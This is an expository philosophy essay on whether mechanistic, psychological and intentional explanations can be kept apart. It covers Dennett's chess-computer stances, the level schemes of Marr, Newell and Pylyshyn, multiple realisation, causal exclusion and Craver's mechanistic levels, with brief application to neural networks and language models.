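# Levels of explanation, and whether the mechanistic, psychological and intentional levels can be kept apart for artificial systems

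## What is a level of explanation, and which levels are in question?

A level of explanation is one of several ways to explain what a system does, each with its own vocabulary and assumptions. To explain why a woman crossed the road, a neurologist might describe the activity of cells in her motor cortex. A cognitive psychologist might describe what her visual system picked out of the scene and how long she held it in memory, and a friend would probably just say that she wanted a coffee and thought the café was open. These explanations do not obviously compete, but philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades about whether the account in terms of cells makes the others dispensable, whether anyone can test one without the others, and whether talk of wants and thoughts describes anything inside the head. Computers entered the argument early, and neural networks have since made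 it harder because a training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines the details of how they work inside.

### One chess computer, three predictions

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave the argument its standard example. He asked how someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

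From the physical stance, she predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle she could trace the effects of her typed move through the circuits until the reply came out on paper. This is the only stance from which she can foresee a breakdown, such as when the machine is unplugged or its casing is full of flood water, because she does not assume that the machine is working. Her prediction fails if she has the physical state wrong, or if the circuit contains something like a radioactive randomiser. The main obstacle is the number of variables. Dennett thought that predicting a whole chess game this way would be possible but pointless.

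From the design stance, she knows the program and follows its instructions to work out the machine's reply. She can ignore what the machine is made of, but she has to assume that each functional part does its job, and a single burnt-out component can make her prediction wrong. She can also choose whether the smallest parts she considers are routines that generate strategies and test their consequences, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches.

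From the intentional stance, she asks which move would be best, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has, and she expects that one. This is a bigger assumption, because she must suppose both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the rational move. A weakness in the program will make the prediction wrong even when every component works. The prediction can also fail for other reasons. She may not know what information the machine has, the position may have no single best move, or she may be a weaker player than the machine and unable to find the best move. The last problem is now the usual one, since chess programs have long outplayed every human. A grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing to one without being able to predict its moves.

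Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's only practical option was the intentional stance. By his definition, a system is intentional if somebody can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. He thought the player's calculation would come out the same if she spoke of "information" and "goal-specifications" instead. One person can also move between stances without contradiction, playing against the computer one day and repairing it the next.

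### Mechanistic, psychological and intentional explanation

Dennett sorted strategies of prediction by what the predictor takes for granted. The wider dispute is about explanations, and it needs slightly different divisions.

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, what they do and how they are organised. A psychological explanation appeals to information-processing states and capacities, such as memory, attention and representation, which often belong to some part of the system. An intentional explanation ascribes beliefs, desires and intentions to the whole system, on the assumption that it is broadly rational. "Intentional" here refers to intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather, and not to doing something on purpose. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour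 by their beliefs, desires and similar states.

Whether an explanation of behaviour is psychological depends on which features of the person it uses. Predicting the behaviour is not enough. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1998) observed in *What is Cognitive Science?* that physics predicts how fast people accelerate when they fall off a building, but this does not make the physical explanation psychological.

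Psychological and intentional explanations are easy to confuse because both concern information. For example, a psychologist might propose a memory buffer to explain how people repeat back a telephone number. The psychologist will want to know how many digits the buffer holds, whether it stores them as sounds or shapes, how quickly they fade and what pushes them out. These questions make little sense for a person's belief that the bakery closes at six. She goes on believing it while she thinks about something else, and nobody supposes that it takes up room needed for other beliefs. The belief combines with her other beliefs and her desires to make some actions reasonable. If she wants bread and it is ten to six, she hurries. The buffer can also hold a string of nonsense syllables, which nobody could believe.

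The computer scientist Allen Newell made the same distinction for machines. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), he described an agent's body of knowledge as having no capacity limit, no encoding and no structure that governs access, so he preferred not to call it a memory. Dennett said that storing information falls short of possessing it in the relevant sense. A man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read has the information on his shelves, but he cannot use it to guide what he does. In the chess computer, a table of piece positions in memory is a stored representation, while the claim that the computer "knows its bishop is pinned" is about what the whole machine will and won't do with that bishop.

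The psychological level is awkward because it describes a system's parts in terms of content (signals, messages, representations), and a message is no use without something to read it. Dennett called this taking out a "loan of intelligence". A theorist who finds a signal in the brain implicitly assumes a reader for it, and must eventually replace that reader with mechanisms that need no intelligence of their own. Dennett thought taking out such loans was the most promising way to find out how a system works. He gave artificial intelligence research as an example, since programmers start from a problem stated in terms of information and decisions and finish with a program.

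So Dennett's three stances do not match the three kinds of explanation one to one. His design stance covers strategy-generators, which are psychological or close to it, as well as transistors, which are not.

### Parts of a thing, or descriptions of it

The word "level" is ambiguous, and some philosophers would prefer to drop it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, would keep it but ask anyone who uses it what is being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. In *Levels*, he argued that the answers vary a great deal, and two of the uses he distinguished matter here.

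In levels of composition, the higher item is a whole and the lower items are its parts. For example, an animal keeps the concentration of its blood plasma steady, and its kidneys contribute to that. The kidneys and the animal are different things, and the animal's regulation could change while the kidneys' contribution stayed the same. Which pieces of a thing count as parts in this sense depends on the activity someone wants to explain, because a part must make a difference to that activity. A pool player's arm muscles are parts of the mechanism that produces the shot, but his hair is not because it doesn't affect the shot.

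Levels of description are more or less abstract descriptions of the same thing. For example, a running program is also a pattern of voltages. The voltages are the program running in that machine, so they do not cause it to run in the way that pressing a key causes a letter to appear. People sometimes mistake two descriptions of one thing for a cause and its effect. Craver borrows an example from an early edition of a cookbook, which explained that microwaves make the molecules in soup rub together and that the friction heats it. But the heat of the soup is just the motion of its molecules.

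Moving from an intentional explanation to a psychological one usually involves two changes. The subject changes from the person to a component, such as a memory buffer, and the vocabulary changes from beliefs to stored items. Much of the trouble in arguments about levels comes from treating these two changes as one.

### The schemes of Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn

The most widely used scheme in cognitive science is David Marr's, which consists of levels of description. Marr, who studied vision, had come to think that neither recordings from neurons nor computer programs would explain it until somebody said what problem vision solves. His example is a supermarket cash register (Marr 1982, *The Philosophy and the Approach*).

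At the computational level, we explain what the device does and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers think a fair total should be like. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order in which the goods reach the register nor splitting them into two piles should change the total. Buying something and returning it should cost nothing overall. These are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr called it a theorem that they define addition. That is slightly too strong, because a register that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would obey all four rules but charge about £1.26 for two £1 items. Marr needs some further condition, for instance that two of the same item cost twice as much as one. Even with this correction, the explanation works by showing how constraints from the task make addition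 the right operation.

At the algorithmic level, one explains how the device performs the computation by specifying a representation for the inputs and outputs and a procedure that turns the inputs into the outputs. The register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes nine. Binary numerals would need a different table of sums. Each representation makes some information easy to extract and the rest harder. Decimal makes it easy to recognise 1000 as a power of ten, for example, but powers of two are much easier to recognise in binary.

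An explanation at the implementational level describes what physically carries out the procedure, which may be notched wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the till. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and held that some phenomena belong mainly to one of them. The afterimage people see after looking at a light bulb, for example, is explained mainly by the eye's physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some neural circuit with two stable states must be involved, but few people would be satisfied by an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional readings. Marr did not always count three levels, and *Visual Information Processing*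 lists four.

Newell took his scheme from computer engineering, where designers already worked with a stack of levels running from physical devices through electrical circuits, logic circuits and register transfers to the symbol level, which is the level of programs. Each level has its own medium (voltages, bits, symbolic expressions) and its own laws. Newell observed that each can be defined either in its own terms or by reduction to the level below, and insisted that both definitions must exist and agree. He proposed adding the knowledge level at the top, where the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. The one law at this level, which he called the principle of rationality, is that if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

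The principle does not always determine what an agent will do. Two actions may serve the same goal, two goals may conflict, or the agent may not know what an action will lead to. Newell added rules for some of these cases but conceded that no version would fix behaviour in all of them, so the knowledge level is only ever an approximation. He still took it to be real. He held that his levels are not optional ways of looking at a machine, because most arrangements of circuitry have no logic-level description, and that whether a given system has a knowledge level is a scientific question whose answer may be no. Dennett's view in 1971 seems different, since he called the adoption of a stance a pragmatic decision. Dietterich applied Newell's idea in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* by asking whether a learning program's knowledge-level description changes over time. Some programs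 gain knowledge, while others only get faster at using what they already had and so learn nothing at the knowledge level.

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Pylyshyn distinguishes three levels: the semantic, the syntactic and the physical. A syntactic explanation mentions only the form of symbols and the rules for handling them. A semantic explanation also mentions what the symbols are about, which is typically something outside the system. In the passages quoted in McClamrock's *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), Pylyshyn's examples of what symbols are about are numbers and somebody's need for assistance.

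| What the explanation mentions | Dennett | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or beliefs, and goals, of a rational whole | Intentional stance | No counterpart | Knowledge level | Semantic level |
| The task, and why this operation suits it | Part of the design stance | Computational level | No separate level | Partly the semantic level |
| Representations and procedures | Design stance | Algorithmic level | Symbol level | Syntactic level |
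| Physical make-up | Physical stance, or design stance where parts are assumed to work | Implementational level | Levels from register transfer down to devices | Physical level |

The schemes agree most about representations and procedures, and least about the top level. Marr's computational level differs from Newell's knowledge level and Dennett's intentional stance because a computational theory need not ascribe beliefs or desires to the system it describes. The computational theory of a cash register, for example, concerns addition and shopping, and ascribes no beliefs or desires to the register. Similarly, part of a person's visual system may have the task of working out the shape of a surface from its shading, while the person believes only that there is a cup on the table and may have no beliefs about shading at all. A computational theory can therefore apply to a part that nobody would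 call a believer, and it can be correct without anyone assuming that the whole system is rational.

The entries in the bottom row differ too. Marr's implementational level describes hardware that carries out the algorithm, while Dennett's physical stance also applies to hardware that has stopped carrying it out.

The philosopher Ron McClamrock made a deeper objection, that Marr and Pylyshyn each conflate two kinds of change. One is a change of grain, in which a theorist breaks an operation into smaller ones. The other is a change of context, in which the theorist describes a part by its local properties instead of its role in the larger system. Context can change while grain stays the same. In an old-fashioned carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, though its size is the same. McClamrock concluded that the number of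 levels of organisation in a system is a factual question to be settled case by case. A computer, for example, may run one program inside another several layers deep, each with its own algorithm. His conclusion seems right, and it is a reason not to expect exactly three levels in a brain or a neural network. It does not affect the distinction between describing a part and ascribing a belief to the whole.

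### Three senses of "separate"

When people ask whether levels can be kept apart, they may be asking about vocabulary, evidence or explanatory worth.

Two levels are separable in vocabulary if we can explain something at one level without using the terms of the other. For example, an engineer can count memory reads and clock cycles to explain why the chess computer took a minute to reply, without mentioning what the computer was considering.

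Two levels are separable in evidence if we can test an explanation at one level without evidence about the other. For example, a player can attack a chess computer's queen in fifty games to test whether the computer protects it, without looking inside the machine.

A higher-level explanation is autonomous if it remains good whatever mechanism realises the states it mentions, and if an account of that mechanism does not replace it. On this view, "It gave up the knight to save the queen" still explains a chess program's move after engineers have moved the program to very different chips. The usual argument for autonomy is that different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level state, which is called multiple realisation.

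An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Newell's levels have separate vocabularies, since programmers can work without knowing circuit theory, yet each level reduces to the one below. Philosophers dispute whether a level that reduces to another can still be autonomous. Marr's levels also have separate vocabularies, but evidence about one can bear on another. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes. Psychophysical experiments, which compare what people are shown with what they perceive, convinced them that the brain uses a different algorithm, but their computational theory did not change. Marr also warned against inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons before knowing what information the system needs to represent. In effect, he was saying that evidence about the parts is hard to use without a higher-level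 theory.

Dennett claimed a very strong separation between evidence for the intentional level and evidence about mechanism. He predicted that if you asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The prediction is safe because it assumes only that mathematicians are competent and willing, and for the same reason its success confirms no theory of how they do the sum. Mistakes are more informative because, as Marr pointed out, different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. If a mathematician slips only when there is a digit to carry, that is evidence about her method. Behaviour can therefore bear on mechanism, mostly where the assumption of rationality breaks down.

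### Neural networks and language models

The artificial systems now at the centre of the dispute are neural networks. A neural network is made of many simple arithmetic units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with the input. The weights start out more or less random. In training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process a huge number of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and the desired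 output is the token that came next. The trained network gives a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce whole sentences. At this stage, the model continues text of any kind. To turn it into an assistant, developers adjust the same weights through further training, typically on sample conversations with helpful replies, and then by a process that strengthens whatever produced replies that people or other models rated highly, or that passed an automatic check such as a test of a computer program.

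Someone playing against Dennett's chess computer could have asked for a copy of its program. The developers of a language model chose the layout of the units and the training procedure, and they can read off every weight and activation, but nobody wrote the procedure that the trained network follows when it answers a question about French history. Philosophers call this condition opacity, meaning that people can inspect all the parts and still not follow the computation. The arithmetic at the bottom level is completely known, and anyone who types a question and expects a sensible answer can take the intentional stance. The account of representations and procedures, in the middle of the table, is missing, and there a researcher is closer to Marr's position with the brain than to Newell's with a computer. She has to discover the design, if there is one, and it is not obvious in advance which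 vocabulary she will need to describe it.

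## Why might an explanation by mental states not depend on the mechanism?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a peg and a board to show how an explanation could be autonomous. The board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. The peg is a cube with sides of fifteen-sixteenths of an inch, so it goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, we could explain this by taking the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board and calculating that no possible path takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was an explanation at all. The peg doesn't fit through the round hole because its diagonal is more than an inch and both the peg and the board are rigid. This explanation would work equally well if they were made of steel.

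The explanation does assume that the peg is rigid, since anyone could squeeze a peg of warm wax through the round hole. Some microstructure must keep the peg rigid, but it doesn't matter which one. Putnam thought that explanations of people's actions by their beliefs and desires are autonomous in the same way.

### The argument from multiple realisation

Putnam and Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, gave the best-known arguments for this view. Neither of them set it out in quite this form, but together their arguments come to roughly the following:

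1. A good explanation cites the features that an outcome depends on, and leaves out details that could have been different without changing the outcome.
2. The same mental state can occur in systems with different physical states, or in one system that is in different physical states at different times.
3. Some generalisations that connect mental states with each other and with behaviour hold whichever of these physical states is present.
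4. So an explanation that relies on one of these generalisations does not depend on which physical state is present, and a description of that state does not replace it.

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think explaining a capacity means describing the mechanism behind it. Most of the dispute, though, has been about the second and third premises.

Putnam's original example of multiple realisation was pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts that in 1967 he was arguing against philosophers who held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. If they were right, people and octopuses in pain must share some physical and chemical state, although their nervous systems are very different. These philosophers also took the identities to be laws of nature, so any creature that could possibly feel pain, even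 one made of silicon, would need to be capable of the same state. Because their claim covered every kind of mental state, a single exception would refute it.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than physics. He argued against the view that all of them must reduce to physics. Suppose a science has a law that events of kind S1 bring about events of kind S2. To reduce this law to physics, we would need two "bridge laws", one that an event is of kind S1 if and only if it is of some physical kind P1, and another that it is of kind S2 if and only if it is of some physical kind P2. We would also need a law of physics that P1 events bring about P2 events.

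Fodor's example was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If silver and copper coins have the same face value, people will spend the copper and hoard the silver. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but people have paid with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description of all these payments would be a long list joined by "or", and for a law, the list would have to include every possible form of payment too. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if the list matched a kind of event that physics recognises.

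Fodor doubted that a list of physical forms is good enough. Even if each physical form of S1 leads by a law of physics to some physical form of S2, joining these laws with "or" doesn't seem to produce another law. For example, it is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but it doesn't seem to be a law that sunlight on plants or friction produces carbohydrates or heat. He admitted that others could still call the combined statement a law, but they could then no longer say that the natural kinds of a science are just the kinds that its laws mention.

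Fodor concluded that we need psychology for more than the practical reason that neurons are hard to observe. Even if we could observe them easily, neurology might not sort events into the groups that psychological generalisations are about. He thought that studying mechanisms could still show how events come to fit a generalisation and why they sometimes don't. For example, a man who wants a coffee and thinks the café is open will usually set off for it, but not if he faints. Physiology explains the fainting, and a psychological theory doesn't need to.

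Fodor said several times that this was an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. He expected computers to support it, because a machine that satisfied a psychological description would do so without satisfying any neurological one. Putnam later went further, arguing that systems in different *computational* states can share a mental state. If he was right, an explanation by beliefs might be independent of representations and procedures as well as of cells and chips, which would make the intentional level autonomous from the psychological level. This possibility matters in practice for neural networks, since two of them can solve the same task by different algorithms.

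### Davidson and the norms of rationality

Donald Davidson's argument that belief is independent of mechanism does not rely on multiple realisation, so it would apply even if everyone had exactly the same kind of brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, the view he called anomalous monism combines two claims: every mental event that causes or is caused by anything is a physical event, and there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. ("Anomalous" here means "not governed by laws".) Davidson derived the first claim from the second by assuming that mental events interact with physical ones, and that wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. If no strict law mentions mental events as such, the law that covers a mental event and a physical one must be a physical law, so the mental event must also be a physical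 event.

Davidson denied that there are strict laws about beliefs because of how we decide what someone believes. Suppose Anna says it is going to rain and then leaves her umbrella at home. Perhaps she doesn't mind getting wet, or she was joking, or she thinks there is an umbrella in the car. To choose between these interpretations, we have to consider what else she says and does and ask which makes her most reasonable overall. Physics also has principles that nobody can give up while still measuring anything. For example, if one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. But these principles don't require us to interpret the thing being measured as reasonable. Davidson concluded that ascriptions of belief and descriptions of the brain are held to different standards, so no strict law could connect them.

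A difference in standards is not quite enough to rule out strict laws. Cooks and chemists use different standards to decide whether something is salt, and they nearly always agree. Davidson also needs rationality to be the final standard for what someone believes, so that if a brain scan conflicted with the best interpretation of everything a person said and did, we would have to accept the interpretation. Anyone who thinks that a belief is an internal state with a certain causal role will deny this.

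His argument also covers less than Fodor's. The *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind* entry *Anomalous Monism* notes that it concerns only states with content, such as beliefs and desires. It doesn't support the autonomy of explanations by memory buffers and the like, because psychologists don't consider what would be rational when they estimate how many digits a buffer holds.

### Do the realisers have enough in common?

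The argument from multiple realisation requires the physical states that realise a belief to be different, yet similar enough for the same generalisations to hold. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1992 that these two requirements conflict. He held that scientific kinds group things by what they can cause, and that on a given occasion a mental state can cause exactly what its physical realiser can cause. If the realisers differ in what they can cause, they do not form one scientific kind, and neither does the mental state they supposedly share. His example was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite alone provide no evidence about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor word for stating laws. In Kim's view, psychology should split into a separate theory for each type of physical structure, and each theory could then reduce to its own mechanism.

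David Lewis had already argued in 1969 that such a split would be harmless. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in people and another in molluscs.

Giving each species its own psychology may not be enough, however. Ronald Endicott pointed out that different parts of one person's brain can come to serve the same function after an injury, during development or when the demands of a task change. If each new realiser needed its own psychology, a stroke patient might need one for before the stroke and another for after it, and neither would be much use to the patient's doctor.

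The comparison with jade is also less convincing for anything that evolution, learning or an engineer has shaped to do a job. Natural selection and learning tend to keep whatever gets the right result, so very different mechanisms can end up alike in the respects that matter for that result. No such process made nephrite behave like jadeite. This is at least part of an answer to the question "Why is there anything except physics?", which Fodor asked while defending his view against Kim, and which Loewer (2009) took as his title. It doesn't explain why there are sciences of things that no person or process selected, such as volcanoes.

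Lawrence Shapiro accepts that different things can do the same job, but doubts that they will share many interesting generalisations. He pointed out in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realisations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. When two things get the same result in different ways, he said, the laws they share tend to be "numbingly dull". All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, and both camera eyes like ours and compound eyes like a fly's let an animal see. On his view, either the things that do the job work in similar ways, and there is no real multiple realisation, or they work in different ways and share few interesting laws.

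The generalisations about mousetraps are dull because they only restate what a mousetrap is for. Generalisations about beliefs and desires can do more. In an example of Pylyshyn's, an American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that he will dial another 1. The prediction relies on what he saw, what he wants and what he believes about emergency numbers, and these can combine in ways that nobody has listed in advance. If he believed he was in Britain, he would dial 999, and if he believed an ambulance was already there, he might not ring at all. People can notice a crash or learn an emergency number in countless ways, and the physiology of each may be quite different. It is hard to see how Shapiro could call this pattern dull, though he could still ask whether the physical differences between callers are of the relevant kind.

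In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Shapiro and Thomas Polger tried to say which differences are relevant. They required two systems to perform the same function in different ways, and the physical differences between them to contribute to the sameness of function. Differences that merely make the systems function differently do not count. They accept that camera eyes and compound eyes pass this test, but think that few of the standard examples from the brain do. One apparent example comes from an experiment in which researchers redirected the nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, but not as well as normal ferrets, so in Polger and Shapiro's view the rewired tissue did not perform the same function.

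If we require the function to be exactly the same, this verdict is fair. Ken Aizawa has argued that even exact sameness is common, because a change in one part of a system can compensate for a change in another. For example, doubling both the length and the cross-section of a wire leaves its resistance unchanged. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that the test is too strict, because it would probably exclude many of the cases biologists study in which living things keep functions going despite damage.

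There is also evidence that brains vary less than Putnam supposed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision from monkeys, which would be surprising if the two species saw by unrelated means. They suspected that philosophers found so much multiple realisation because they described mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Described this way, a hungry person and a hungry octopus are in the same mental state, while two people whose brains differ by a few cells are in different brain states. John Bickle noted that flies, sea slugs and mice all use some of the same molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. In contrast, Carrie Figdor cited brain-imaging studies in which different areas were active in different people doing the same task, or in one person who did it twice.

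The similarities between animals are largely due to common ancestry, so they give no reason to expect the same mechanisms in a computer. But a computer is not automatically a clear case of multiple realisation. Polger and Shapiro insist that two systems can behave in the same way without sharing the psychological function that produces the behaviour. A machine that answers like a person is a second realiser of a person's mental state only if it has that state, and people usually disagree about whether it does.

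Even if multiple realisation were undisputed, it would not show that psychology is irreducible. The molecules of a gas can move in a vast number of ways that give the same average kinetic energy, and so the same temperature, yet the reduction of temperature to molecular motion is a standard example of successful reduction. Temperature can still explain things despite this reduction. If a balloon swells in the sun, "the air inside got warmer" explains the swelling however the individual molecules moved. So an explanation can be autonomous in the sense used here even when the states it mentions reduce to something else.

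### What is left for a belief to cause?

Kim also objected more generally that physical causes leave nothing for beliefs to cause. Suppose that Anna believes it will rain and takes her umbrella. Her arm moved because signals from her brain made her muscles contract, and this explanation is complete without mentioning her belief. Most philosophers also think that mental states "supervene" on physical ones, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. So Anna's belief supervenes on some state of her brain, and in the circumstances that state was enough to make her take the umbrella.

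Kim then adds an exclusion principle, which List and Menzies state in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*: if one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. It follows that Anna's belief did not cause her to take the umbrella, unless the belief is the brain state. People who rely on multiple realisation usually can't accept that identity, because they have just argued that the two are distinct.

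The usual exception to the principle is an effect with two independent sufficient causes, such as a death by firing squad, where we can ask whether the prisoner would have died if one soldier had not fired. List and Menzies think that beliefs do not fit this exception. On this view, Anna's brain state could not be present without the belief, so we can't ask what she would have done in that case.

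The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* considers whether the exclusion argument, if it works for psychology, would also apply to economics, geology and biology. If it did, inflation and erosion would cause nothing either, which is a reason to examine the exclusion principle closely.

Stephen Yablo challenged the exclusion principle with an example that The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet target. The target's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, so the exclusion principle implies that its being red did nothing. But its being red seems to be what made her peck, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. In Yablo's terms, being red is proportional to the effect, while being scarlet is too specific.

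Yablo thought that mental states are related to brain states roughly as red is to scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that the two relations differ. For example, a shade of red can't also be a shade of some unrelated property, and the analogy would require something similar of brain states. Christian List and Peter Menzies avoid this difficulty by keeping the idea of proportionality without the comparison to colours. Like James Woodward, they start from the idea that we could change an effect by changing its cause. On Woodward's interventionist account, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention changes X without affecting Y by any other route.

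List and Menzies turn this into a test with two conditions. The presence of a property makes a difference to an effect if the effect occurs in all relevantly similar situations where the property is present, and in none where it is absent. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. The property that made the difference was "at least 150 mg". "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition because 100 mg would not have cured him, and "exactly 150 mg" fails the second because 200 mg would have.

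### Four brain states and an umbrella

To apply the test to Anna, suppose her brain can be in any of four states. States m1 and m2 both realise the belief that it will rain, and lead her to take the umbrella. In m3 and m4 she does not believe it will rain, and she leaves the umbrella at home. In all four states, she wants to stay dry and the umbrella is by the door. Anna is actually in m1. Imagine a scientist can switch her brain from one state to another without changing anything else.

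| Intervention | Is she in m1? | Does she believe it will rain? | Does she take the umbrella? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her in m1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch her to m2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switch her to m3 | No | No | No |
| Switch her to m4 | No | No | No |

In every row, Anna takes the umbrella if and only if she believes it will rain. Being in m1 fails this test in the second row, where she is no longer in m1 but still takes the umbrella. So m1 was sufficient for her action, but the belief made the difference. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause rules out the lower-level one.

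The result changes if m2 makes Anna so anxious about the rain that she forgets her umbrella. She could then have the belief and still leave without the umbrella, so the belief would fail the first condition and m1 would be the difference-maker. If instead m2 is physically possible but remote, so that the only relevantly similar alternatives to m1 are m3 and m4, the belief and m1 both pass the test, and neither excludes the other. List and Menzies conclude that whether a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one depends on the system. They expect that relations between beliefs and actions usually survive small changes in the brain, but only experiments can confirm this for a particular system. Those experiments require knowing which other states the system could easily have been in, which is evidence about the mechanism. So we may need to examine the mechanism to test the claim that an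 explanation doesn't depend on it.

Woodward discussed a real case roughly like this. Richard Andersen and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The program relied on average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. List and Menzies infer that the monkey's intention caused the reach, rather than the exact sequence that realised it. That is plausible, although the program was wrong about a third of the time and the prediction came from recording neurons, not from switching them between states as in Anna's case.

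The monkey example also shows a weakness in the argument. An average firing rate does not depend on the exact sequence, but it is still a fact about neurons. If it makes the difference to where the monkey reaches, a neuroscientist can explain the reach at the right level of detail without mentioning intentions. Likewise, "Anna's brain was in m1 or m2" passes the test as well as "she believed it would rain". So the table shows that m1 is too specific, but not that we need the word "belief". Fodor would reply that "m1 or m2" is just a list, and that we need the belief to explain why those two states belong together. Whether he is right depends on whether neuroscience has its own reason to group them, as it does for sequences with the same average firing rate.

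Kim would make a different complaint, because by causation he meant production, in which a cause generates its effect, and he took this to be stronger than the effect's depending on the cause. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it just means being sufficient for something in a wide range of circumstances, then a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his not becoming pregnant. This is a good objection to equating production with sufficiency, but Kim could reject that definition and say that production involves a continuous physical process, like the one that runs from Anna's brain to her arm. In that sense, the table doesn't show that her belief produced anything. It may still show what we should mention to explain why she took the umbrella, which is all that the autonomy of an explanation requires.

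Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, separates two easily confused principles: that a sufficient physical state excludes the belief as a cause, and that the belief and the physical state can't both be causes. The pigeon is a counterexample only to the first, and List and Menzies needed a separate argument to show that the second can fail too. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and doubts that exclusion fails for difference-makers. Beebee is fairly confident that some defence of this kind succeeds, and thinks Woodward's is the most likely to.

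None of these defences shows that Anna has a belief, because the example stipulated that m1 and m2 realise one. From the table alone, we could equally say that they realise a habit of picking up the umbrella on the way out. To tell the two apart, we would have to change something else, such as what Anna wants. If she wanted to get wet, a belief that it was going to rain should lead her to leave the umbrella behind, while a habit would probably make her take it anyway. If she has the belief, she should also bring in the washing, and she should change her mind if she looks outside and sees a clear sky.

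## Does knowledge of mechanisms absorb psychological explanation?

The kind of reduction that Fodor argued against requires bridge laws between psychology and neuroscience, but neuroscientists rarely look for such laws. To explain how an animal remembers its way home, they identify which parts of its brain are involved, what each part does, and how the parts work together. So someone can agree with Fodor that there are no bridge laws and still think that a good psychological explanation is only a first, incomplete account of how the brain works. Some of the "new mechanists" in the philosophy of science hold this view, including Craver, one of the best known.

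### Levels of mechanisms

On Craver's account, what a component does is one level below what the mechanism does as a whole, and each component may be a mechanism with components of its own. His main example is spatial memory. A mouse repeatedly put in a pool of milky water with a platform hidden just below the surface learns to swim more or less straight to the platform. The top level is the whole animal learning its way around. One level down, the hippocampus, a region of the brain, forms something like a map of the place. It can do this partly because some of the synapses, the junctions between its cells, grow stronger with use, a process called long-term potentiation. One level below this process is the NMDA receptor, a protein on the receiving cell. It opens when a chemical signal arrives from the sending cell while the receiving cell is already active, and this starts the changes that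 strengthen the synapse. A biochemist could continue down to the structure of the protein.

Researchers can show that something is a component of a mechanism by intervening on both the part and the whole. Blocking the receptors should make the mouse worse at learning its way around, and setting it a route to learn should change what the receptors do. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, treat passing both tests as sufficient for being a component but not necessary. For example, the walls around the pistons in a car engine don't change while the engine runs, but they are still parts of it.

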